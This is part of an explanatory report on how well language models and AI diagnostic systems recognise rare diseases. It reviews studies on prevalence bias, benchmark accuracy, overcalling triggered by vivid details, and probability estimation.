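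Language models are harder to correct in this way because they have no fixed list of diseases, and nobody knows exactly what base rate a model has learned for each one.

### Frequency in text and frequency in life

Training text doesn't mention diseases in proportion to the number of people who have them, so a model can't reliably infer base rates from how often each disease appears. Doctors publish case reports about unusual cases rather than ordinary headaches, and exam questions tend to favour diseases that are instructive rather than common. White and Horvitz found a similar distortion in the web pages about muscle twitches.

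In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared how often diseases are mentioned with how common they really are. They counted how often each of 89 diseases appeared near words for a sex or an ethnic group in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. For 15 of the diseases, they also found consistent American prevalence figures. The table shows five of those diseases, with the counts for men and women added together.

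| Condition | Mentions near a word for men or women | Men with the condition, per 10,000 | Women with the condition, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deafness | 51,062 | 1,850 | 1,230 |
| Arthritis | 250,639 | 1,890 | 2,370 |
| Hypertension | 501,536 | 2,610 | 2,530 |
| Diabetes | 806,501 | 1,020 | 890 |
| Heart attack | 493,598 | 400 | 210 |

Hypertension and heart attacks are mentioned almost equally often, although hypertension is about eight times as common. Relative to prevalence, heart attacks are mentioned nearly 50 times as often as deafness. Writers may reasonably give heart attacks more attention because they kill people, but a model that estimated prevalence from mentions would be badly wrong.

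These counts are crude. A passage that mentions both men and women may be counted twice, and the counts depend heavily on wording. "Visual anomalies" had only 909 mentions, presumably because most people use other terms for poor eyesight. The table shows that how often a condition is mentioned can differ from how common it is, but since none of the 15 conditions is rare, it doesn't show how large that difference is for rare diseases.

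Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether models correctly rank groups by how often they have a disease. They measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". The resulting rankings had almost no relation to real disease rates. Llama 3, for example, ranked Asian Americans first among five ethnic groups for all 15 diseases, although they had the lowest real rate for 11 of them. The rankings matched the training text somewhat better, but still poorly. The probability of a sentence also depends on its wording, so the models might have done better if asked directly.

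Medical language on the web also differs from what doctors write in their notes. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that jargon common in clinical notes is often rare in training text, and that models understood a term better if it appeared there more often. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), which uses the same set of test questions, found that a few appearances can be enough for a large model to understand a term. But an abbreviation that doctors write every day can evidently still be unfamiliar to a model.

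### What six models knew about rare diseases

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) tested six models on all 10,892 disease entries in Orphanet. That is more than Orphanet's own count of diseases, presumably because the entries include groups and subtypes. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and four open models, all six now well behind the best. For each entry, the researchers asked for the main symptoms and the genes responsible, then compared the answers with expert-maintained databases.

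The lists of symptoms matched poorly. The researchers divided the number of symptoms two lists shared by the number of different symptoms across the two, and the median score was below 0.10 for every model. For example, if a model and a database each listed 15 symptoms and had 3 in common, the score would be 0.11. On a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for related symptoms, the two commercial models scored about 0.55 and the open ones about 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1.

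The models did better on genes than on symptoms. Claude recalled a median of 64% of the genes in the databases and GPT-4o 61%, while the open models recalled 35% to 50%. Groza and colleagues suggest that this is because each gene has a standard name, whereas writers describe the same symptom in many ways. But every model also listed genes that weren't in the databases.

Some of the additions were correct. The researchers reviewed 130 symptoms that the commercial models had proposed in parts of the body that Orphanet didn't mention for that disease. Published evidence supported 42% of them, another database already listed 27%, and 31% were invalid. An adviser with this knowledge would sometimes link a symptom to the wrong disease, but it would also sometimes identify a real symptom that Orphanet lacks.

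The models knew the rarest diseases about as well as the less rare ones. Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a disease's prevalence and how closely the symptoms a model gave for it matched Orphanet's. They conclude that models don't merely reflect how often things appear on the web. But they compared the models' knowledge of a disease with the number of patients who have it, not the number of documents about it. A disease with 50 known patients and hundreds of research papers may be easier to learn than one with thousands of patients whom nobody has studied. The result is compatible with Kandpal and colleagues' finding, and it suggests that prevalence is a poor guide to which diseases a model will know.

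The models also had knowledge that they didn't use well. The researchers put each model's lists of symptoms into LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by likelihood ratios, and tested it on more than 8,000 patient descriptions. LIRICAL did as well with Claude's lists as with Orphanet's, though worse than with the best expert database. When the researchers asked the models directly for a diagnosis, the share of cases with the correct disease among the first ten answers rarely exceeded 10%. This fits the idea that going from a disease to its symptoms is easier than the reverse, although diagnosis also requires a model to weigh a long list of findings.

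### How the same text can lead to either error

The blood result in the first section raised the probability of a 1-in-10,000 disease to about 1%. A model could get this wrong if it in effect used the disease's share of what it had read about similar patients as its base rate. If that share were 1%, the model would put the probability after the same result at 50% and frighten the patient. If the share were one in a million, it would put the probability at 0.01% and dismiss the disease.

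Models don't explicitly do this calculation, but it suggests which error each disease might lead to. Few people have ALS at any one time, but a great deal is written about it, so the more obvious danger is that a model will overcall it. A newly discovered genetic disease with three published cases is more likely to go unmentioned. One disease can produce both errors if its typical form is well known and its unusual forms are hardly documented.

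Training text also contains correct figures for how many people have a disease. A model may well have learned the prevalence of ALS and give it when asked. But it also has to use that figure when somebody mentions a twitching calf without asking how common ALS is.

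## How often do AI systems find a rare disease when the patient has one?

In published tests, language models working alone rank the right rare disease first in about a third of cases on average. Systems that combine a model with search tools, databases or special training do so in about half. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, calculated these averages from 15 studies covering 39,529 cases. Individual results ranged from 19% to 82%, depending largely on which patients the test included and what the system could look up.

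Nearly all the patients in these tests had a rare disease, so the results measure how often AI systems miss one but provide little evidence about how often they diagnose one in patients who don't have it. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the figures probably understate what AI can do now.

### Language models against Exomiser

Geneticists had software for this task before LLMs existed. One widely used program, Exomiser, compares a patient's symptoms with the known features of each genetic disease and can also search the patient's DNA for the cause. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) tested Exomiser against seven LLMs on 5,213 patients from published case reports, who had 378 genetic diseases between them.

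Each patient had a list of findings, 16 on average, in a standard medical vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology. The LLMs received a short text giving these findings and the patient's sex and age. Exomiser received the same findings, without genetic data.

| Right disease | Ranked first | In the top 3 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (best LLM) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
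| Meditron3-70B (best medical LLM) | 19% | 28% | 31% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, did not include the right disease in its first ten answers in 63% of cases. All three models with extra medical training did worse than the four general ones. One of the three, Medfound-176B, was right in about one in a thousand cases, but Reese and colleagues couldn't get the version its developers had tuned for diagnosis.

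The test suited Exomiser in some ways. The program suggests only diseases from catalogues of rare and genetic conditions, so it never wrongly suggested a common illness. That helps when every patient has a genetic disease, but it would be a serious weakness in a family doctor's office. The team also includes developers of Exomiser. The LLMs had to work from bare lists of findings, many of which came from tables in the original articles. Using lists may not have mattered much, because Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference between systems that worked from coded findings (39.6% right) and those that worked from ordinary clinical text (47.3%).

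Reese and colleagues scored the answers with a program, which gave credit for the right group of diseases even if the genetic subtype was wrong. In most earlier studies, people decided whether an answer was close enough. Two scorers in one such study agreed on only 66% of their scores. The choice of cases can affect results even more than the scoring method. In an earlier test with 63 textbook-style descriptions of genetic conditions, models had the right answer in their top ten 81% to 89% of the time.

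### A language model with 40 tools

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, got much better results by connecting a language model to more than 40 tools. *Nature* published the final version in February 2026. Their system, DeepRare, works in four steps:

1. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, turns the doctor's notes into standard findings.
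2. The system searches the web, the medical literature and rare-disease databases. It also looks for similar patients in a library of 67,795 earlier cases.
3. It runs older diagnostic programs on the findings, and runs Exomiser if the patient's genetic data are available.
4. The language model drafts a list of diseases, looks up each one and discards those that don't fit. If none is left, the system starts again with a wider search.

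Given only symptoms, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in an average of 57% of cases across the test sets. The best single model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, did so in 33%. Most of the difference came from DeepRare's tools. On five public test sets, GPT-4o was right 26% of the time by itself and 55% of the time as the core of DeepRare, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 27% to 57%. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that looking things up helps most with rare facts.

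DeepRare also did better than five doctors with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, it ranked the right disease first in 64.4%, compared with an average of 54.6% for the doctors. It included the right disease in its first five answers in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the doctors. The doctors could use search engines, but they saw only a list of findings and couldn't question or examine the patients. DeepRare could also search a library that included 4,845 earlier cases from the same hospital.

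Genetic data improved its results further. The table shows how often each system ranked the right disease first for patients at two Chinese hospitals who had their protein-coding genes sequenced.

| | Xinhua Hospital (168 patients) | Hunan Children's Hospital (162 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRare, symptoms only | 39.9% | 33.3% |
| Exomiser, symptoms and genes | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| DeepRare, symptoms and genes | 69.1% | 63.6% |

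### Why Exomiser won one comparison and lost the other

The two studies' results are more consistent than they first appear. Language models on their own did similarly in both, with 24% for the best model in one and 26% to 33% for the leading models in the other. The system that beat Exomiser was DeepRare, a language model whose tools include Exomiser. That comparison therefore shows how much the rest of DeepRare adds to Exomiser. It added about 22 correct diagnoses among the 168 patients in Shanghai and 9 among the 162 in Hunan, though the Hunan difference could be due to chance.

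Neither study ran DeepRare on the 5,213 case reports, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test Exomiser on symptoms alone. The closest substitute for a direct comparison is a result that Nguyen and colleagues report for another system, RareSeek, on cases from the same collection that Reese and colleagues used. RareSeek reached 41.4% when it could look up links between diseases and symptoms in expert databases, while models without such help got 19% to 24%. This suggests that LLMs do worse largely because they have to rely on memory, but it doesn't prove that RareSeek would beat Exomiser's 35.5%, because the sets of cases weren't identical.

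The studies also tested different patients. Nguyen and colleagues compared the Phenopacket Store, the collection of cases used in the Exomiser study, with RareBench, a public set that supplied much of DeepRare's test material. The correct disease was ranked first in an average of 21.7% of cases from the Phenopacket Store and 52.0% of cases from RareBench. They point out that 52.8% of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29.3% in RareBench.

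That comparison exaggerates how much the choice of patients matters, because the RareBench average includes systems with tools and the other average doesn't. The best models used alone scored 20% to 24% on the Phenopacket Store and 32% to 46% on RareBench. Rarity can't fully explain this gap either. A third set of cases, MAC Medline, has about the same share of extremely rare diseases as RareBench, yet models used alone scored only 16% to 20% on it. Each of its 301 diseases appears in essentially one case report, while RareBench has several patients for many of its diseases. Models were probably trained on more text about diseases with many published patients.

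Models may even have been trained on text about the test patients. Nguyen and colleagues judged all 19 results in their analysis to be at high risk of bias, 18 of them for this reason. None of the studies followed new patients forward in time. Accuracy can also fall sharply on diseases that weren't in the training set. After special training, a system called MINT correctly diagnosed 47.6% of patients whose diseases had been in its training set, but only 7.0% of patients with other diseases.

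More elaborate systems aren't always more accurate. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* describes a system that searched case reports in several ways, reranked the results and used captions from medical images. It put the right disease in its top ten in 55% of 10,895 cases. A much simpler classifier, which weighs the words in a report by how distinctive they are, reached 63%. Its training gave rare and common diseases equal weight, much like the logit adjustment in the previous section.

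### Before and after the decisive tests

A family doctor who sees a patient with a rare disease usually has much less information than the author of a case report. RareArena tests AI models in each situation separately. Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Cross-Care*, built it from case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles. In the "screening" task, the model gets only what doctors knew before the tests that confirmed the disease. In the "confirmation" task, it gets those test results as well.

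GPT-4o, from 2024, was the best of the ten models in both tasks:

| | Cases | Diseases | Ranked first | In the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 49,760 | 4,597 | 33.1% | 56.9% |
| Confirmation | 22,901 | 3,522 | 64.2% | 85.9% |

The two tasks have different numbers of cases, so some of the gap could come from differences between patients. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) avoided this problem by giving models the same cases in stages. It used 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage, and 28 of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease. DeepSeek-V3 identified 9 of the 28 rare cases from the initial information and 20 once it had the examination and test results. Doubao 1.5, another Chinese model, went from 10 to 22. Accuracy on the COPD cases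 was between 82% and 93% at every stage.

One rare disease can't represent thousands, but the pattern matches the one in RareArena. It matters for diagnostic delay because doctors seldom order the decisive tests unless they already suspect the disease. An adviser that recognises a rare disease only from the test results can help patients whose results nobody has interpreted correctly, like the 31 at the Hannover kidney clinic, but it can do less for a patient whose doctor is still treating back pain and hasn't ordered the tests.

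The 33% may also be too optimistic for that early stage. Doctors write case reports after they know the answer, so they tend to include the findings that turned out to matter. Every patient in the task also has a rare disease, even though the task is called "screening". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in DeepRare, which they designed mainly for patients who already know they may have a rare disease. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for that earlier stage, in which several LLM programs search a hospital's electronic records for patients who might need genetic sequencing.

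### Patients from hospital notes

Hospital notes are messier than case reports. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find mentions of rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Four medical students checked the mentions and confirmed rare diseases in 145 patients. This share is much larger than in the general population, as expected in a hospital.

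The researchers extracted about 128 other findings per patient from the discharge summaries and asked five open models for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, ranked the right disease first 20% of the time and in the top ten 40% of the time. For Mixtral, the weakest, the figures were 7% and 23%.

Whether or not a model succeeded, the patient usually had at least one finding that the Orphanet database lists for the disease, so a lack of information wasn't the main problem. Models did better when many of the patient's findings matched the textbook description. When a patient has 128 findings, most may concern other illnesses or the treatment, and the model has to work out which ones belong together.

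The test may be harder than real diagnosis. A patient with a rare disease can be in hospital for a broken hip, and the discharge summary may contain little about the rare disease once its name is removed. Results from five open models also may not apply to all LLMs. But DeepRare had trouble with MIMIC-IV patients too, even with all its tools. It ranked the right disease first for 29% of the 1,875 MIMIC-IV patients in its own test set, compared with 73% on RAMEDIS, a set of metabolic cases that researchers had submitted.

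### Reopening 376 unsolved cases

All of these tests use patients whose diagnosis is on record. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study at Boston Children's Hospital that instead used cases earlier analyses had failed to solve. Researchers from the hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave 376 such cases to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the literature as it reasons. *NEJM AI* published the results in June 2026.

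For each case, the model received coded symptoms, occasional doctors' notes and a filtered table of genetic variants, usually with data from both parents. It had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and justify it. At least two team members reviewed each proposed explanation. The team counted an explanation as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory had confirmed the variant and the clinical team had told the family.

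| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of cases. More than half were sudden deaths, many of which may have no single-gene cause. Among the other 176 cases, the yield was 9.1%. The psychosis yield is based on two diagnoses, so it could easily have been half or twice as high.

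Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the research team's records didn't include them. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases. The seven are good evidence that the model can find the right answer, since the answer wasn't in the files that it and the reviewers had. But with better records, the team could have found those seven without AI.

One of the new diagnoses was for a woman whose muscles had begun to weaken when she was nine. She learned the cause about a week before her 28th birthday. In one of the psychosis cases, the model inferred that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although the variant table didn't list the deletion. It based this on a run of poor-quality readings there, together with the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. Genome sequencing then confirmed the deletion.

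The 4.8% yield doesn't measure how often the model finds a genetic disease when the patient has one, because nobody knows how many of the 376 people have a disease that current science can identify. The team also ran the model on solved cases. It named the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 people with various rare conditions, and was right both times for 45 of 57 people with neuromuscular disease. In a further 15 cases it always named the right gene. The researchers used these cases to refine their instructions to the model, so its accuracy on new cases may be somewhat lower.

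The model also gave a confidence score with each answer. In the solved cases, the lowest score for each case averaged 85.6 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or didn't know. The scores helped reviewers decide where to look first, but OpenAI stresses that they aren't calibrated probabilities.

A high-scoring answer would be less likely to be right in an unsolved case than in a solved one, even if the score separated right from wrong answers equally well in both groups. Suppose a high score is eight times as common with right answers as with wrong ones. Among the solved neuromuscular cases, where 79% of the answers were right, a high score would raise the probability of a right answer to 97%. Among the unsolved ones, where 6.6% led to a diagnosis, it would raise the probability to only 36%. Reviewers used to trusting high scores on solved cases would trust high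 scores on unsolved cases far too much.

The study didn't measure how much work the wrong suggestions caused. The model had to propose an explanation for every case, so as many as 358 suggestions may have led to no diagnosis, or about 20 for each diagnosis made. The number could be lower if the model sometimes said that it didn't know, and reviewers could presumably dismiss many suggestions quickly. Under the threshold model, 20 false leads for one diagnosis would be a good rate if each took an expert ten minutes, but perhaps not if each took a day and required new laboratory tests. The researchers also didn't measure the time saved, the cost or any change in patients' care. They had no comparison group of specialists who reread the same files with the latest literature, so some of the gain may come from new knowledge rather than the model.

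### The right disease in the wrong place

When DeepRare missed a rare disease, it had more often weighed the findings wrongly than got facts wrong. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which it had failed to put the right disease in its top five. In 41%, it had given the findings the wrong weight or, in this report's terms, misjudged their likelihood ratios. For example, it sometimes made too much of a positive antinuclear antibody test, which is not specific to any one disease, and too little of a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which was a much stronger clue. Factual errors in its reasoning accounted for only 2.5% of the failures, and misuse of what it had looked up for another 2.5%.

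In another 38.5% of the failures, DeepRare chose a disease that looks almost the same as the right one. Some of these pairs differ mainly in the gene responsible, so no adviser could reliably separate them by symptoms. A patient diagnosed with the lookalike may still reach the right specialist and genetic test, so this error is much less harmful than attributing the symptoms to a common disease.

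*Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* examines whether models favour common diseases. It introduces DiagRare, a set of 696 vignettes covering 58 diseases. The vignettes list both the findings the patient has and those that are absent. Five models' accuracy ranged from 31.6% to 100%.

In 278 of its 476 errors, the weakest model gave the same common diagnosis to patients who had 45 unrelated diseases among them. Its answers were about as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 10 diseases instead of 58. A high base rate can't justify repeating that diagnosis so often, because one disease can't plausibly explain the symptoms of 45 unrelated ones.

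Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, made a subtler error. When the patient had a rare disease, the model listed that disease among its top three diagnoses 99.7% of the time but ranked it first only 86.3% of the time. According to the paper, the model identified the right candidates, but how common each disease is then distorted their ranking.

Ranking a common disease above a rare one that fits the case better can be correct if the common disease is frequent enough to outweigh the poorer fit, as long as the rare one stays on the list. DiagRare's 696 vignettes average exactly 12 per disease, so the test probably includes rare diseases as often as common ones. A model that used realistic base rates would lose points on such a test.

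Consistent with this, Claude's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 97.0% as the vignettes listed more findings that the patient did not have. Absent findings can rule out a common disease, and once they do, its frequency no longer matters. Adding positive findings made Claude less accurate. This is harder to defend, since true information about a patient should help on average.

Older models may not use negative findings as well. Wang and colleagues examined the models' errors in their rare cases and found that neglect of negative evidence was among the most prominent causes, along with overlooking specific features of the disease. They also looked for cases in which a model noticed the clues to a rare disease but still preferred a common one, a pattern that resembles zebra retreat in doctors.

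### Good final answers, poor early lists

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers revealed each case in stages, following the order in which a doctor would work. They asked first for the differential diagnosis, which is the list of possible conditions, and then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The cases weren't specifically about rare diseases, but an adviser has to think of a rare disease at the differential stage.

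Models failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions in many cases. Their failure rate for the final diagnosis was below 40%, according to HealthDay (2026). Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on one answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down.

The 80% failure rate makes the models look worse than they are because the scoring was strict. Each question asked for all the correct options from a set, and an answer passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has eight options and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all eight right only 17% of the time. Questions about the final diagnosis probably have fewer correct options, which makes them easier to pass. On a more lenient measure, which appears to give partial credit, the models' overall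 accuracy was between 81% and 90%. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest stage on that measure, about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis, so the gap is real even if the failure rate exaggerates it.

The researchers had also kept web search and any optional reasoning setting off to compare the models on equal terms. These features should help most with rare diseases, judging by Calderon and colleagues' results for reasoning and DeepRare's for search. Even so, models designed for reasoning did better overall than the others. The study didn't test doctors on the same questions, so it can't show whether they would have produced better lists.

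For rare diseases, the more serious limitation is that the failure rate combines two opposite errors. A model failed if it either left out a dangerous possibility or added one that the answer key didn't include.

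## Do AI systems suspect rare diseases in patients who have common ones?

AI systems often suspect a less likely disease when the patient's story contains a detail that suggests it. In the most direct test of this, adding one such detail led three of the strongest models of mid-2026 to choose the less likely disease in 59% of cases, compared with 28% for clinicians. But the models had to name a single disease without reasoning first, and the less likely disease was never the right answer, so the test can't show how many correct diagnoses models would miss if they were made less suspicious. Newer models handle probabilities well on artificial problems when they can reason, but the evidence from realistic patients comes mostly from older or smaller models.

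### One added detail

The tests in the previous section could hardly detect overcalling, because nearly all their patients had a rare disease. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, by Nadkarni and Omar, describes a test designed to detect it. Their team at Mount Sinai, a medical school and hospital group in New York, ran the test on models available in June 2026.

The team wrote 100 cases about everyday complaints such as coughs, chest pain, headaches, rashes and tiredness. Each case has two versions, identical except that the second adds one detail, such as a recent trip, an unusual job or an illness in the family. Both versions offer the same four diagnoses. One is the intended answer, and another is the "lure", a plausible disease that the added detail brings to mind but the team judged less likely than the intended answer.

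In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The intended diagnosis is an ordinary upper-airway infection. The second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago, a detail meant to prompt a wrong diagnosis of malaria.

A lure has to be less likely than the intended answer for this patient, but it doesn't have to meet the legal definition of a rare disease. The study therefore measures whether a vivid detail makes an adviser overrate an unlikely explanation.

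The researchers gave all 100 cases to 22 models. They also recruited 47 clinicians, including 20 fully trained doctors, 17 residents and eight medical students. Each clinician answered 24 questions drawn from 21 of the cases, and half of those questions included the added detail. Both models and clinicians had to choose the single most probable diagnosis.

### The 21 cases that clinicians also saw

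| | Chose the lure, without the detail | Chose the lure, with the detail | Correct, without the detail | Correct, with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Three frontier models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |

The models were more accurate than the clinicians when the detail was left out, but their overall accuracy fell to about half that of random guessing when it was included. Every model chose the lure more often than the clinicians did. GPT-5.5 (53.6%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (57.1%) chose it least often, while Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, chose it every time.

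Small differences between models probably mean little. The researchers ran the third frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, twice with the same settings. The published totals imply that it chose the lure about 85% of the time in one run and 67% in the other.

Caution seems to explain few of the clinicians' mistakes. When they chose a lure, they gave their reason on the form. In 61% of the 157 cases with the added detail, they said they had anchored on a detail, and in only two cases did they say they wanted to rule out a serious disease. The 12 family doctors chose the lure only 5% of the time. This could fit Koehler's conclusion that people rely more on base rates they have learned through experience, since family doctors see ordinary coughs and headaches every day. But the groups are tiny, and differences in how the researchers recruited them may explain the result.

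The detail also had an unusually large effect in the 21 shared cases. Subtracting those cases from the totals for all 100 leaves 79, in which the three frontier models chose the lure about 29% of the time without the detail and 48% with it. This increase of about 20 percentage points is still a clear effect, but the increase in the shared cases was 59 points. The 59% and 85% figures are therefore poor estimates of how often models overcall in general.

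In those 79 cases, the frontier models chose the intended answer only about 56% of the time even without the added detail. They may overrate the lures even when nothing in the story points to them, but some of the intended answers may also be debatable. Doctors on the study team checked the answers against published evidence on how common each disease is. The only outside check comes from the 21 shared cases, where the clinicians usually agreed with the intended answers when the added detail was absent.

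The choice of answer key also affects which bias a test finds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the lure in 93% of the shared cases that included the detail, yet its main error in the DiagRare vignettes was ranking common diseases above the correct rare one. The model may well make both errors, but a test in which the common disease is always correct can't detect a bias towards common diseases.

### How instructions changed the error rate

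The models also answered all 100 cases under two other sets of instructions. One told them to prioritise base rates and common causes, and to treat vivid details such as travel as "non-decisive unless they materially change the probability". The other told them to act as a risk-averse clinician who wants to avoid missing rare or serious diseases. The table shows the results for the three frontier models.

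| Instructions | Chose the lure, without the detail | Chose the lure, with the detail | Correct, with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22.6% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Prioritise base rates | 15.9% | 25.6% | 68.5% |
| Avoid missing rare or serious diseases | 42.2% | 73.5% | 23.5% |

A few sentences of instructions could halve the error or raise it by almost half. The 20 models in the study's main group responded similarly, choosing the lure in 57.9%, 35.1% and 75.1% of cases with the detail. With the base-rate instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 was about as accurate with the detail (75.0%) as without it (74.8%).

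The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because those instructions nearly gave away the answer. They told the models not to rely too much on travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation, which are the kinds of detail the researchers had added. The lure is never the most probable diagnosis in the final set of cases, so a program that deleted every mention of travel before answering would have done well, although it would be dangerous in a clinic.

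The cautious instructions told models to choose among the four options and give substantial weight to unusual exposures and other warning signs, but didn't ask for the most probable diagnosis. A model that chose malaria may have been following them, so the 73.5% isn't purely an error rate. It does show what could happen if a company told its medical chatbot never to miss anything serious. Even without the added detail, the frontier models chose the lure in 42% of cases under the cautious instructions, up from 23%.

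The researchers also used a program to search samples of the models' explanations for set phrases. Under the neutral instructions, 16.6% of the answers without the detail were wrong but highly confident, compared with 40.2% of the answers with it. The share of explanations with language about base rates fell from 39.8% to 29.4% when the detail was included. This kind of search can't show what caused a model's choice, but the confident wording still matters because a patient who reads it has no way of knowing that the answer is doubtful.

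### Should the man with the fever have a malaria test?

Nigeria has more malaria cases than any other country, and the disease can kill within days without treatment. Standard travel-medicine advice is to test promptly for malaria in anyone who develops a fever after visiting a place where it spreads, even if malaria isn't the most likely explanation.

The formula for the testing threshold shows why. Suppose that an early diagnosis is worth 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the difference between full health and death, that unnecessary malaria treatment does a harm of 0.01, and that the blood test itself does a harm of 0.0005. Suppose also that the test detects 95% of infections and wrongly flags 2% of people without one. The threshold is then

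(0.02 × 0.01 + 0.0005) ÷ (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.7%

These numbers are illustrative, but on these assumptions a man with a 3% chance of malaria should have the test, even though he almost certainly has something else. If an early diagnosis were worth only a tenth as much, the threshold would be about 7%, so the test would not be worthwhile at 3%. The higher value for early diagnosis seems closer to the truth, because malaria can kill a healthy 22-year-old.

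A good adviser would therefore tell him that he probably has a common virus but needs a malaria test today. The study's format doesn't allow this answer. A doctor who chose the virus and ordered the test would get the same score as one who chose the virus and sent the man home. A doctor who chose malaria because it was the most urgent possibility would be marked wrong.

The probability of malaria in this case is also unclear. The relevant base rate is the rate of malaria among people who have a fever after a trip to Nigeria, which is much higher than the rate among all 22-year-olds with a fever and a cough. The probability also depends on where the patient stayed, for how long, and whether he took tablets to prevent malaria. The study team judged malaria far less likely than a common virus. If that judgement is wrong, some of the models' apparent errors in this case were correct answers.

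Without cases in which the lure is correct, nobody can calculate how many more real cases the models would miss under the base-rate instructions. Suppose 1,000 travellers have a fever and 50 of them have malaria. If the frontier models' average rates applied to the other 950, the base-rate instructions would reduce the number wrongly diagnosed with malaria from about 480 to about 240. If the instructions also made the models miss ten more of the 50 real cases, they would prevent about 24 false alarms for each additional miss. That would not be worthwhile if a false alarm led to a quick blood test, but it could be if it led to surgery.

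Most of the errors can't be excused on the grounds that a test for the unlikely disease might be sensible. The models were asked for the most probable diagnosis, and naming an unlikely disease gives the patient false information. The study is stronger evidence that models misstate probabilities than that they give harmful advice.

### What models say when asked for a probability

Asking a model for a probability avoids forcing it to choose a single answer. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the questions that Morgan and colleagues had put to 553 practitioners, and ran each one 100 times. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers. The table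 gives the median estimates.

| | Correct range | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 70% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive result | 3–9% | 8% | 3% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before the test | 1–4.4% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after a positive result | 2–11% | 69% | 11% |
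| Urinary tract infection, before the test | 0–1% | 26% | 15% |
| Urinary tract infection, after a positive result | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% |

In all four cases, GPT-4's estimates had a lower average error than the practitioners' both before the test and after a negative result. It also correctly answered 2% to the Casscells question, which most of the practitioners got wrong. But the question has been in print since 1978, so GPT-4 may have learned the answer as well as the method.

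On the more realistic cases, GPT-4 was sometimes right because two errors cancelled out. After a positive mammogram, it raised its estimate of the probability of breast cancer from 1.4% to 8%. The starting estimate was too high, and the adjustment was too small because it implies a likelihood ratio of about 6, while the true ratio is between 13 and 33. For ischaemia, GPT-4 started with a reasonable estimate of 2.5% but raised it to 69% after a positive stress test. That implies a likelihood ratio of more than 80, while the true ratio is 2 to 2.7.

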